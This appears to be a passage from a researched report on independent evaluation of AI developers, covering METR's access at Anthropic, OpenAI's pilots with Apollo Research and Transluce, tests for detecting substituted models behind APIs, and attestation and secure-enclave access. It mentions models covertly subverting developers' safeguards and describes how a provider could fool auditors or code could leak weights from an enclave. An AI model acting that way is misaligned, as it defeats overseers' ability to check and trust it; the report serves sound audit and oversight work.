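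Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published. Because METR was there to study non-public information, this right covered nearly all the new evidence. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, the evaluators said they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

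Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its policy on scaling models safely, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", according to Brinsa.

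Outside readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment, because the published evidence leaves open how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main benchmark analysis estimated a speedup of 1.9 times, but other assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. A reader who has only the benchmarks can't tell whether the rate of progress has barely risen or nearly tripled. METR had more evidence to narrow the range, but it still would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

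METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could easily have assumed the speed-up was further below two, and they would not have learned how unsure the company was.

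In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator with only the public report would have had much less basis for disagreeing with Anthropic about the threshold.

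### The terms Anthropic announced in October

While that assessment was under way, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement. It gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so it wants evaluators to see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

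METR appears to have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, including roughly the same tools. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. Anthropic can't veto publication, and it can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model design information. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes these terms.

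The November assessment was still subject to the wider right to redact anything non-public, probably because the work had started in August. METR's later reports should show whether the new categories are narrow in practice. "Information about the design of its models" could cover anything from a single diagram to most of what an evaluator learns about training.

### OpenAI's pilots with Apollo Research and Transluce

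OpenAI announced its pilots on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's rules cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

Apollo Research and Transluce have published the most detail about their conditions. The table draws on Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

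| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Question | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI detect it? | How well do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and gaming of the tests? |
| What OpenAI opens | At first, selected models (some unreleased), versions saved during training, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models with raw reasoning, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
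| Further access | Apollo can ask to speak to staff who are not on a pre-approved list | Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Two reports, including the questions Apollo could not assess | One report, without results on internal-only models |

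Both groups can explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report. So if Transluce finds its most serious problem in an internal-only model, the committee will learn of it but the public won't.

Apollo accepted an unusual restriction on publishing what OpenAI's employees tell it. Either OpenAI must formally attest to the information or Apollo must establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that her team left a batch of failed test runs out of a summary. If Apollo finds the runs in the records, it can report them. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI to confirm what she said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

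The rule has some merit, since employees can misremember and a casual remark is poor evidence of what a company did. But it gives OpenAI a say over the evidence most likely to reveal a gap in the records. Asking for an attestation may also identify the person who made the remark, particularly when an evaluator has spoken to only a few people.

Transluce has promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Unlike Apple's log of developers' requests, this list will come from the evaluator, so OpenAI can't make its record look better by counting a refused request as withdrawn or still under discussion.

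OpenAI also agreed to let METR examine its largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for signs of misbehaviour. METR sets its own priorities, but the agreement limits the first phase to that run. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks like a contractor's, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

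### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's employees already had a reason to be careful about what they told evaluators, because the company had dismissed three members of its safety team around the start of October. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. The other two were Mikita Balesni, who had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

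OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident.

The three denied any wrongdoing in their communication with METR and denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

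Outsiders can't determine which account is right. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share more than the company has authorised. But OpenAI hasn't said publicly what Korbak did wrong, so colleagues who read about his dismissal can't tell which conversations are safe and may have fewer of them.

In a joint letter on 8 October, the three warned that dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized". They feared the company would use their case to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end the work, and it signed an agreement with METR the following month. The November pilots were more limited than OpenAI had promised in September, but no public evidence connects those limits to the dismissals. No one has shown that employees now tell evaluators less, though it would be surprising if the episode had no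 effect.

Apollo's list of approved contacts may help the people on it, because they know that OpenAI has allowed them to talk. But it is likely to discourage other employees from raising concerns. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the list approaches the evaluators, OpenAI has to be involved before they can have a substantive conversation.

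### Whether the evaluators are independent

Gyges (2026) made the most direct attack on these arrangements, before most of them began. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges answered no, arguing that METR was too close to the company and too small, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thought the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic.

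Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR addresses financial dependence by refusing payment, but friendship can also make people reluctant to criticise.

METR's published criticism is a better defence of its independence. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, using some non-public material. It concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's claim of very low risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the overall conclusion only because of evidence from elsewhere. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published this. But METR admitted in the same month that its relationships with developers had influenced its choices,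 so its willingness to criticise does not show that those relationships have no effect.

The objection that companies can revoke access is harder to answer. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Microsoft couldn't dismiss the Technical Committee from its campus either, because a court judgment had put it there. Anthropic would at least have to end its arrangement in public, which could embarrass it, whereas the companies in METR's spring trial could have left without the public noticing.

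Staff numbers support Gyges's complaint about size. METR's November assessment took about half a person-year, and Apollo's pilot would take about two if all six people worked full time. The Committee at Microsoft had 12 people for its prototypes and related checks alone. Evaluators can now use AI to analyse data, so each may get through more records, but they still have to interview staff and decide which records to ask for.

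Participants have criticized the scope of the OpenAI pilots. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access", but Transluce said its terms were not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

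In December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale's researchers doubted that Apollo could reach a definitive result with so little access.

In November, OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. But the lack of an industry standard does not explain why the pilots fell short of the standard Altman had set. OpenAI also told NPR that evaluators could ask to speak to people outside the approved list. The pilots were a first attempt, and Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

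### Completeness when the developer chooses the evidence

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. One claim in the OpenAI pilot is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' safeguards during internal use. Apollo could disprove this with a single clear transcript. To confirm it, Apollo would need the records of all internal use, or at least a sample that it drew from those records itself.

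Suppose a developer has a million transcripts and 20 of them show such an attempt. If the evaluators draw 100,000 at random and recognise every attempt they read, their chance of missing all 20 is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12 percent

If the developer picks the 100,000 transcripts, nobody outside the company can calculate the chance that they include any of the 20 attempts. If all 20 happened in an internal tool whose logs the developer left out, the evaluators will miss them however many transcripts they read. An assessment of one part of one model's training could not confirm a claim about internal use.

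The same limit applied to METR at Anthropic. By comparing two versions of a report, METR could establish that the public one left out something important, but not that the private one was complete. It does not help much that the access exceeded METR's expectations, because an evaluator forms its expectations without knowing everything the company has.

Transluce's list of refused requests will reduce the problem, because readers will know about at least some of the evidence that OpenAI withheld. If OpenAI refuses to provide the transcripts from a particular training run, readers can discount any conclusion that depends on them. But the list won't include transcripts from runs that Transluce didn't know about and so couldn't request.

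An AI evaluator could adapt the Committee's source-code search at Microsoft by searching a developer's records of training runs and internal tools for evidence that nobody had offered, and could follow up on a dataset that an engineer mentions in passing. OpenAI's pilots leave little room for this because evaluators get preselected records and no access to Slack. METR's six employees at Anthropic have a better chance because they can use many of the internal tools and talk to staff more freely. Even so, they would need to know which systems the company's risk staff can search but they can't.

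## Experiments on whether an outsider can tell which model is being served

Most evaluators still work through an API and have to take the developer's word for which model is answering. Since 2024, researchers have tried to check this from the answers alone. With a few hundred requests, their tests can usually tell one company's model from another's, but they often miss a compressed copy or an earlier release of the same model. Evaluators have more reason to worry about these substitutions, because developers keep changing a model until they release it.

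### How a two-sample test works

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one odd reply proves little. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared batches of answers instead. They studied Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, so they could run a genuine copy as a reference. Their test has five steps:

1. Choose some prompts. They took 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and asked for a continuation of up to 50 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
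2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the reference copy and the same number from the API, using the same settings.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Compare the average count for pairs from the same batch with the average for pairs from different batches.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with two batches that both come from the reference copy, to see how large a difference chance alone produces. If the API's result is larger than 95 percent of these, conclude that its answers follow a different pattern.

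Suppose two answers from the reference copy match at 20 positions on average, as do two answers from the API, but an answer from one matches an answer from the other at only 16. The distance between the batches is:

20 + 20 − (2 × 16) = 8

If the same model had written both batches, the third average would also be about 20 and the distance would be close to zero.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered by compressing the weights or adding a hidden watermark to the text. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4 percent. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints at nine companies for less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, even though the researchers had lowered the false-alarm rate to 1 percent and accepted two common levels of numerical precision as genuine.

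The 11 endpoints that failed were not necessarily running the wrong model, since compression, a software error or an undisclosed change of settings could also have altered their answers. Some differences were large, though. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the researchers disclosed this in the paper and published their code and data for others to check.

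### How many answers a test needs

An evaluator could also give both models a benchmark and compare their pass rates. This takes far more answers than most people would guess. Suppose the named model passes 65 percent of tasks and the substitute passes 60 percent. The evaluator accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In the standard formula, these choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84:

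tasks for each model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40) ÷ (0.65 − 0.60)² ≈ 1,470

Detecting a difference of 2.5 points would take about four times as many tasks, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. If the evaluator already knew the named model's pass rate exactly, it would need to run only about 730 tasks through the API. Giving both models the same tasks and comparing their results task by task can also reduce the number.

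A pass rate ignores how a model fails. Imagine asking both models the same question repeatedly, in a new conversation each time, and getting these answers:

| Answer | Named model | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 65% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 5% |
| C | 5% | 35% |

The pass rates are still 65 and 60 percent, but the models make different mistakes. A chi-squared test, which compares the counts of all three answers, needs only about 25 answers from each model to reach the same error rates. If both models instead split their wrong answers between B and C in the same proportions, the test would need about 1,800 answers from each, more than a comparison of pass rates needs.

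*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds a test on this principle. The test asks models to choose from short lists of items such as letters, numbers or colours, because different models tend to choose different answers even when none is correct. Five such questions, asked 50 times each, clearly separated nearly all of the 240 pairings tested among 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four models whose costs were calculated, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The method doesn't require access to the weights, so it works on closed models, but the auditor needs a trusted source of reference answers. The paper mostly uses the developers' official APIs, which an auditor can't rely on when the developer is under suspicion.

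### Compressed models and partial swaps

A provider can secretly save money without replacing the whole model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of doing this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* Text classifiers trained to tell a model's answers from those of a copy with compressed weights did no better than chance. Benchmarks were little better. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.17 percent on a general knowledge test, and its compressed copy scored 77.84. Asking a model for its name also failed, because a hidden instruction could make it give a different name.

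Cai and colleagues also mixed answers from the genuine model with some from a compressed copy. When the copy supplied 20 percent of the answers, the two-sample test detected it only about 5 percent of the time, no more often than it would wrongly flag an honest provider. Mixing makes the provider's answers more like the genuine model's, so the difference is harder to detect. In the invented question above, if the provider swaps models on one request in five, the shares of A, B and C become 64, 25 and 11 percent, and the auditor needs about 355 answers from each source instead of 25.

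Substitution is harder to detect because honest providers run the same model with different randomness settings, repetition penalties or standing instructions. An auditor who tolerates these differences may also miss a substitute. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that two earlier tests, including Gao's, had no power to detect 10 percent substitution with 200 requests once the tests allowed for this variation.

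Their own test measures how surprising each answer would be if the named model had written it. Changing the model's settings makes the whole batch of answers more or less surprising, while using another model for some requests adds a few outliers. The test adjusts for any shift in the whole batch, then counts the outliers. With 200 requests, 10 percent of them answered by a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent at each of 26 ordinary endpoints.

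The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When it was served from the developer's own platform and produced long answers, the detection rate never rose above 7 percent, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers coming from the substitute. An evaluator checking whether a developer has provided last month's version faces a similar comparison. The test also requires the named model's weights, which evaluators of closed models rarely have.

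False alarms are still common when an honest provider uses unusual settings. When Miao and colleagues made larger changes to GPT-6 Sol's instructions, such as giving it a persona, their test flagged it every time, even though the model itself was the same. Using the same settings on both accounts avoids this, and *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) recommends restarting the test if the provider updates the model partway through.

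Complete swaps happen in the resale market. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 24 endpoints at three unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and 11 failed an identity check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, according to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 percent of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37 percent through the resellers. These resellers have little reputation to lose, so the findings are weak evidence about how developers treat evaluators.

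### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

A tested model can differ from the released one even when no one secretly swaps them. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. These votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the site let a few developers test several versions privately and publish only their preferred version's score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most.

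In the paper's simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of its comparisons with the lower-rated model. Some of the gain is luck, because ratings vary by chance and even a developer that submits identical copies can pick the one with the highest score. Each score may accurately record the votes, but the published one will still tend to be too high.

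The best-known case is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta advertised an Arena rating of 1417, which put the model in second place. The announcement noted that the rating was for an "experimental chat version", but people could not download that version. The downloadable version came 32nd when the Arena later ranked it.

Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions and that this one was optimised for chat. It also denied training its models on test questions. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Meta had disclosed the difference, so this was not a covert substitution, but a reader who saw only the ranking would have been misled about the released model. Because Meta had published the weights, anyone could run the released model and compare, which outsiders could not have done with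 a closed model.

### Why questions alone cannot prove honesty

If a developer can recognise every question an auditor asks, it can serve an acceptable model to the auditor and a worse one to its customers. The auditor would receive the same answers, with the same probabilities, as if the developer served the acceptable model to everyone. No statistical test can distinguish the two situations, however many questions the auditor asks.

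*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves a version of this for audits of whether a system treats groups of people equally. If the auditor has only one channel to the system, it can't detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. The argument rests on three assumptions, and an auditor can try to break each of them:

- **The developer recognises every audit question.** This fails if some questions come through an undisclosed account and look like ordinary use.
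- **The developer can give the answers an acceptable model would give.** This is difficult if the auditor is testing for a skill that none of the developer's models has. It is easy if the auditor is looking for a dangerous skill, because the developer can use a weaker model.
- **The auditor has no evidence except the answers.** Customers' transcripts or an inspection of the servers would provide some.

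A dishonest provider may not need a second model to deceive an auditor. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, consider an audit with 200 questions about each of two groups. Changing one answer moves a group's rate by half a percentage point, so a provider whose gap between the groups' rates is one point over the limit can hide the excess by changing two of the 400 answers.

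They also cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had tracked the keywords Japanese officials used to look for scam advertisements. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found, which made its ad library look cleaner to the officials.

Their remedy is to make the provider answer a much larger set of questions and commit to its answers. The auditor then retrieves only some of them, through an encrypted lookup that hides which ones it chose. The provider has to change many more answers to be confident of passing. The auditor also includes questions whose normal answers it already knows, perhaps because it has asked them through the public API. If it has 20 of these and the provider can't tell which they are, the chance of catching a provider that changes two answers in 400 is:

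1 − (1 − 2/400)²⁰ ≈ 10 percent

If the provider has to change 40 answers in 400, the chance rises to about 88 percent. The known answers must come from a setting where the provider did not expect an audit, so the method still depends on a second source of evidence, which an evaluator may not have before a model's release.

### Hardware attestation and cryptographic proof

Hardware attestation gives the evaluator evidence besides the model's answers. The developer runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that protects the software and data in it from tampering. The system calculates a digital fingerprint of the software and weights, and the hardware signs it with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. It also has to confirm that its requests are going to that machine.

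Confidential computing reduces throughput only modestly when engineers configure the system well. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of less than 3 percent on a small Llama model handling 64 requests at once, but about 15 percent with a single request. On newer Nvidia chips, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of 1 to 3 percent with careful configuration and 30 to 40 percent with standard software.

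But the evaluator now has to trust the chip maker's keys and hardware security instead of the developer's word. Song (2026) also points out in *FlashProve-Next* that this form of attestation depends on particular graphics chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A developer that uses those chips would have to move the model to other hardware for the test, and the evaluator might be testing a different installation from the one that serves customers.

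Someone who holds the weights can check answers without special hardware. The method in *DiFR* (2025) recomputes each answer from the weights, settings and random seed, and tests whether any mismatch is too large to be ordinary numerical noise. Developers of closed models are unlikely to give outside evaluators the weights, but they might let a government body hold a copy.

With a cryptographic proof, the evaluator doesn't need to see the weights or trust the chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then supplies a proof that running those weights on the prompt produced the answer. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) generated a proof for a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. Making the proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answer.

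Six cents is cheap for one disputed answer, but proofs for an evaluation with 300,000 calls of that length would cost about $19,000 and occupy one graphics processor for almost 11 months. Proofs for frontier models are likely to cost more. Solberg's proofs also leak information about the weights, so they suit only open models. Anthropic's FlashProve system hides the weights, but Song reports that each proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to process the same input.

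Both systems produce proofs about a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because rounding errors vary on ordinary servers. Solberg's version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. The proof therefore applies to the public service only if the developer also serves the whole-number version to customers.

Checking only part of the computation takes less work but gives weaker assurance. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divided a run of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 pieces and proved five of them in 21 minutes. They always check the first and last pieces and choose the other three at random. If one of the 161 pieces in between is false, they have a 1.9 percent chance of catching it, and they would need 160 independent audits of the same fault to reach 95 percent. Song's design proves samples from the model as the provider normally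 runs it, but at the default settings a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass.

Neither attestation nor proof establishes that the weights belong to the model the developer advertises, because a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name" (Lim and Yong). The developer would have to give the evaluator the fingerprint before testing and show that the public service has the same one after release. A mismatch would have immediately distinguished the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick. A harmless update would also cause a mismatch, so the evaluator would still need to find out what had changed and perhaps repeat some tests. The fingerprint should also cover the developer's standing instructions and filters, because changing those can alter a model's answers without changing its weights.

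## Security and confidentiality as reasons to withhold

An evaluator who could see inside a model would have to infer less from its answers. Developers refuse such access partly to keep trade secrets from rivals and partly because a leak could endanger the public. Antitrust authorities have usually answered the trade-secret argument by letting the company charge for a licence. They have found security and privacy arguments harder to answer, because the risk can be real even when the company exaggerates it.

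### Why a leaked model is worse than a leaked protocol

If a licensee had leaked Microsoft's protocol documents, Microsoft would have lost some royalties and its rivals would have gained. But anyone who obtains a model's weights can run the model on their own computers and train away its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor their use or revoke their access.

In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded report for the British defence think tank RUSI, uses this as an example of accidental exposure. The report also describes WormGPT, a tool for criminals whose creator claimed to have further trained an openly available model on data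 about malware.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of copies. If ten evaluators each hold the weights and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10 percent. Some findings are as hard to take back as leaked weights. If an evaluator publishes a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, the developer can block the prompt, but people who have already used it keep the instructions.

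Security is a strong reason not to hand out model weights. It is a weaker reason to stop evaluators from studying a model that stays on the developer's servers, which is the access they usually ask for. Evaluators also can't check a claim that information is too dangerous to share without seeing the information, so a company can use the same claim to hide something embarrassing.

### Microsoft's security exception

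Section III.J of the US Department of Justice's *Third Revised Proposed Final Judgment* contains the American exception. Microsoft could withhold parts of an API or protocol if disclosure would make "a particular installation or group of installations" less secure. The exception applied to systems that encrypt data, check users' identity, block viruses, prevent piracy, or manage software licences and digital rights. The clause gives keys, authorization tokens and enforcement criteria as examples of what could be withheld. On a natural reading, Microsoft could keep secret the key to one company's server but not servers' general method of checking keys, which rivals needed.

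A second clause let Microsoft set conditions for licensing security-related technology. A licensee had to have a reasonable business need and no record of piracy, and might have to pay for a Microsoft-approved tester to check its program. eWeek's *Microsoft Gets Away With One* objected that the security-related categories could cover almost anything: "Find me an API that has no connection with any of these functions." The objection had some merit, since authentication alone affects much of what a server does.

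Microsoft decided what to withhold, and the clause did not require it to justify each omission. The plaintiffs could inspect the source code and ask the court for an order, but they first had to give Microsoft a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. The main protection against abuse was that the Technical Committee could read the code Microsoft withheld.

### The Digital Markets Act's integrity test

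According to the European Commission's *Interoperability*, the EU's Digital Markets Act lets gatekeepers take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of their systems, provided they justify those measures.

In its 2025 decision on Apple, the Commission interpreted integrity narrowly. Wolters Kluwer explains that the Commission treated it as separate from security and privacy because lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as justifications and rejected them. Apple also could not restrict other companies merely because it distrusted them, since nobody else could verify its judgement. Apple wants lawmakers to repeal or overhaul the duty and make the Commission consider security and privacy.

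The Commission was more lenient in July 2026, when it let Google certify rival AI assistants for sensitive Android features. One criterion is whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google can suspend a certified assistant on consistent evidence of practices that could cause serious and immediate harm. Google also appoints the body that hears appeals.

According to Wolters Kluwer, this contradicts the Apple decision. The Commission may have had a good reason, because an assistant that can operate other apps can do more damage than a pair of headphones. But Google now makes the first decision about its own competitors, using criteria that no automated test can check.

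### Privacy and Google's search data

Privacy complicated the sharing of search data because the people at risk were users, rather than Google or its rivals. Google originally released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. Rijo, citing the full decision, reports that this rule excluded nearly all unique queries from the first dataset. Only one company had taken a licence, and it had acquired only a small sample.

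The Commission instead applied a threshold to each part of a query. A name, address or ordinary word passes if more than 50 signed-in users have included it in their searches. If only one person typed "plumber open sunday dundrum blue door", Google's rule would remove the query, while the Commission's would keep it if each word was common enough. The new threshold removes 10 to 20 percent of unique queries.

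Because some risk remains, the Commission added other protections. Each query must come from a group of at least 1,000 users with the same location, device type and language. Recipients must keep the data in a separate environment and may not try to identify anyone. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* points out that the Commission leaves some personal data in the dataset because removing all of it would make the data less useful.

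Google said its security team took less than two hours to link queries to named people. The Commission replied that Google had spent at least two months testing the proposed measures, with 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts, and had picked worst-case examples. It also said Google had not shown that an attacker could find a chosen person, reliably identify random users or identify large numbers of them. Google did find an error in the report on the Commission's own tests, which gave one method of linking queries a success rate of 20 percent instead of about 50 percent. The Commission called this a clerical error that did not affect its findings.

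Google could argue for its own method, but the Commission made the decision after commissioning independent tests. Under the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), Google may still assess whether a recipient poses a serious cybersecurity or data protection risk. The Commission says Google must ask it for an exemption to refuse a company on public security grounds.

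### Ways to give access without giving copies

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site inspection because it lets the evaluator work directly with the weights while the developer keeps control of them. But they consider it infeasible as a general rule, since governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying and no international body exists to send them. Voluntary visits are easier to arrange, as METR's work at Anthropic shows.

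They also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any analysis on a model without copying its weights. In the simplest version, the evaluator sends code to the developer, who runs it and returns the results. But the developer then sees the test and could alter the results.

Secure enclaves, the trusted execution environments used for hardware attestation, can protect both the evaluator's code and the developer's weights. Both enter in encrypted form, and neither side can read what the other put in. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters, but later tests on Nvidia's chips suggest that speed is no longer the main obstacle.

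Code written to steal the weights could still hide pieces of them in its results, so the developer has to limit how much data leaves the enclave. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the evaluator may export 100 megabytes a day, copying all the weights would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

The same limit affects activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. If the model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token, then one token generates:

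100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 2 megabytes

The evaluator could export the activations for only 50 tokens a day, less than a paragraph of text, so it would have to analyse activations inside the enclave and export only the results.

Hurel and colleagues add more ordinary precautions. Developers can screen evaluators' staff, log their sessions, require hardware security keys and make credentials expire automatically. Contracts can require evaluators to report breaches and destroy data. Tlaie and Farrell warn that such contracts should not weaken protection for whistleblowers.

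A secure environment also has to be ready on time. In the search case, the Commission's experts asked Google for data on 11 February 2026 and got effective access only on 8 April, partly because of problems with Google's cloud environment. At one point Google said the environment had no room for more accounts, and it replied that it had never intended the environment for privacy testing. An AI evaluator with 20 business days would have run out of time during that eight-week wait.

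### RUSI's access and risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues rated the risks of different kinds of access, drawing on three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts in all. A "high" rating means the access is a primary route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. A "medium" rating means the access makes the harm easier to cause, and a "low" rating means it contributes only indirectly. The table shows some of their ratings.

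| Access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

A developer can use the matrix to match precautions to a request. An evaluator who only wants test results, for instance, mainly needs a safe place to store them. The matrix also shows why a high rating can't justify a refusal by itself, since prompting a model is rated high and developers sell that access to the public.

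The row for reading internals combines weights with activations. Its theft rating is high because someone could copy the weights, which an evaluator can't do just by reading a few activations. A developer that cited this rating against a request for activations would be exaggerating the risk. Hurel and colleagues separate the two elsewhere, placing selected activations at a middle level of access and the full weights at the top.

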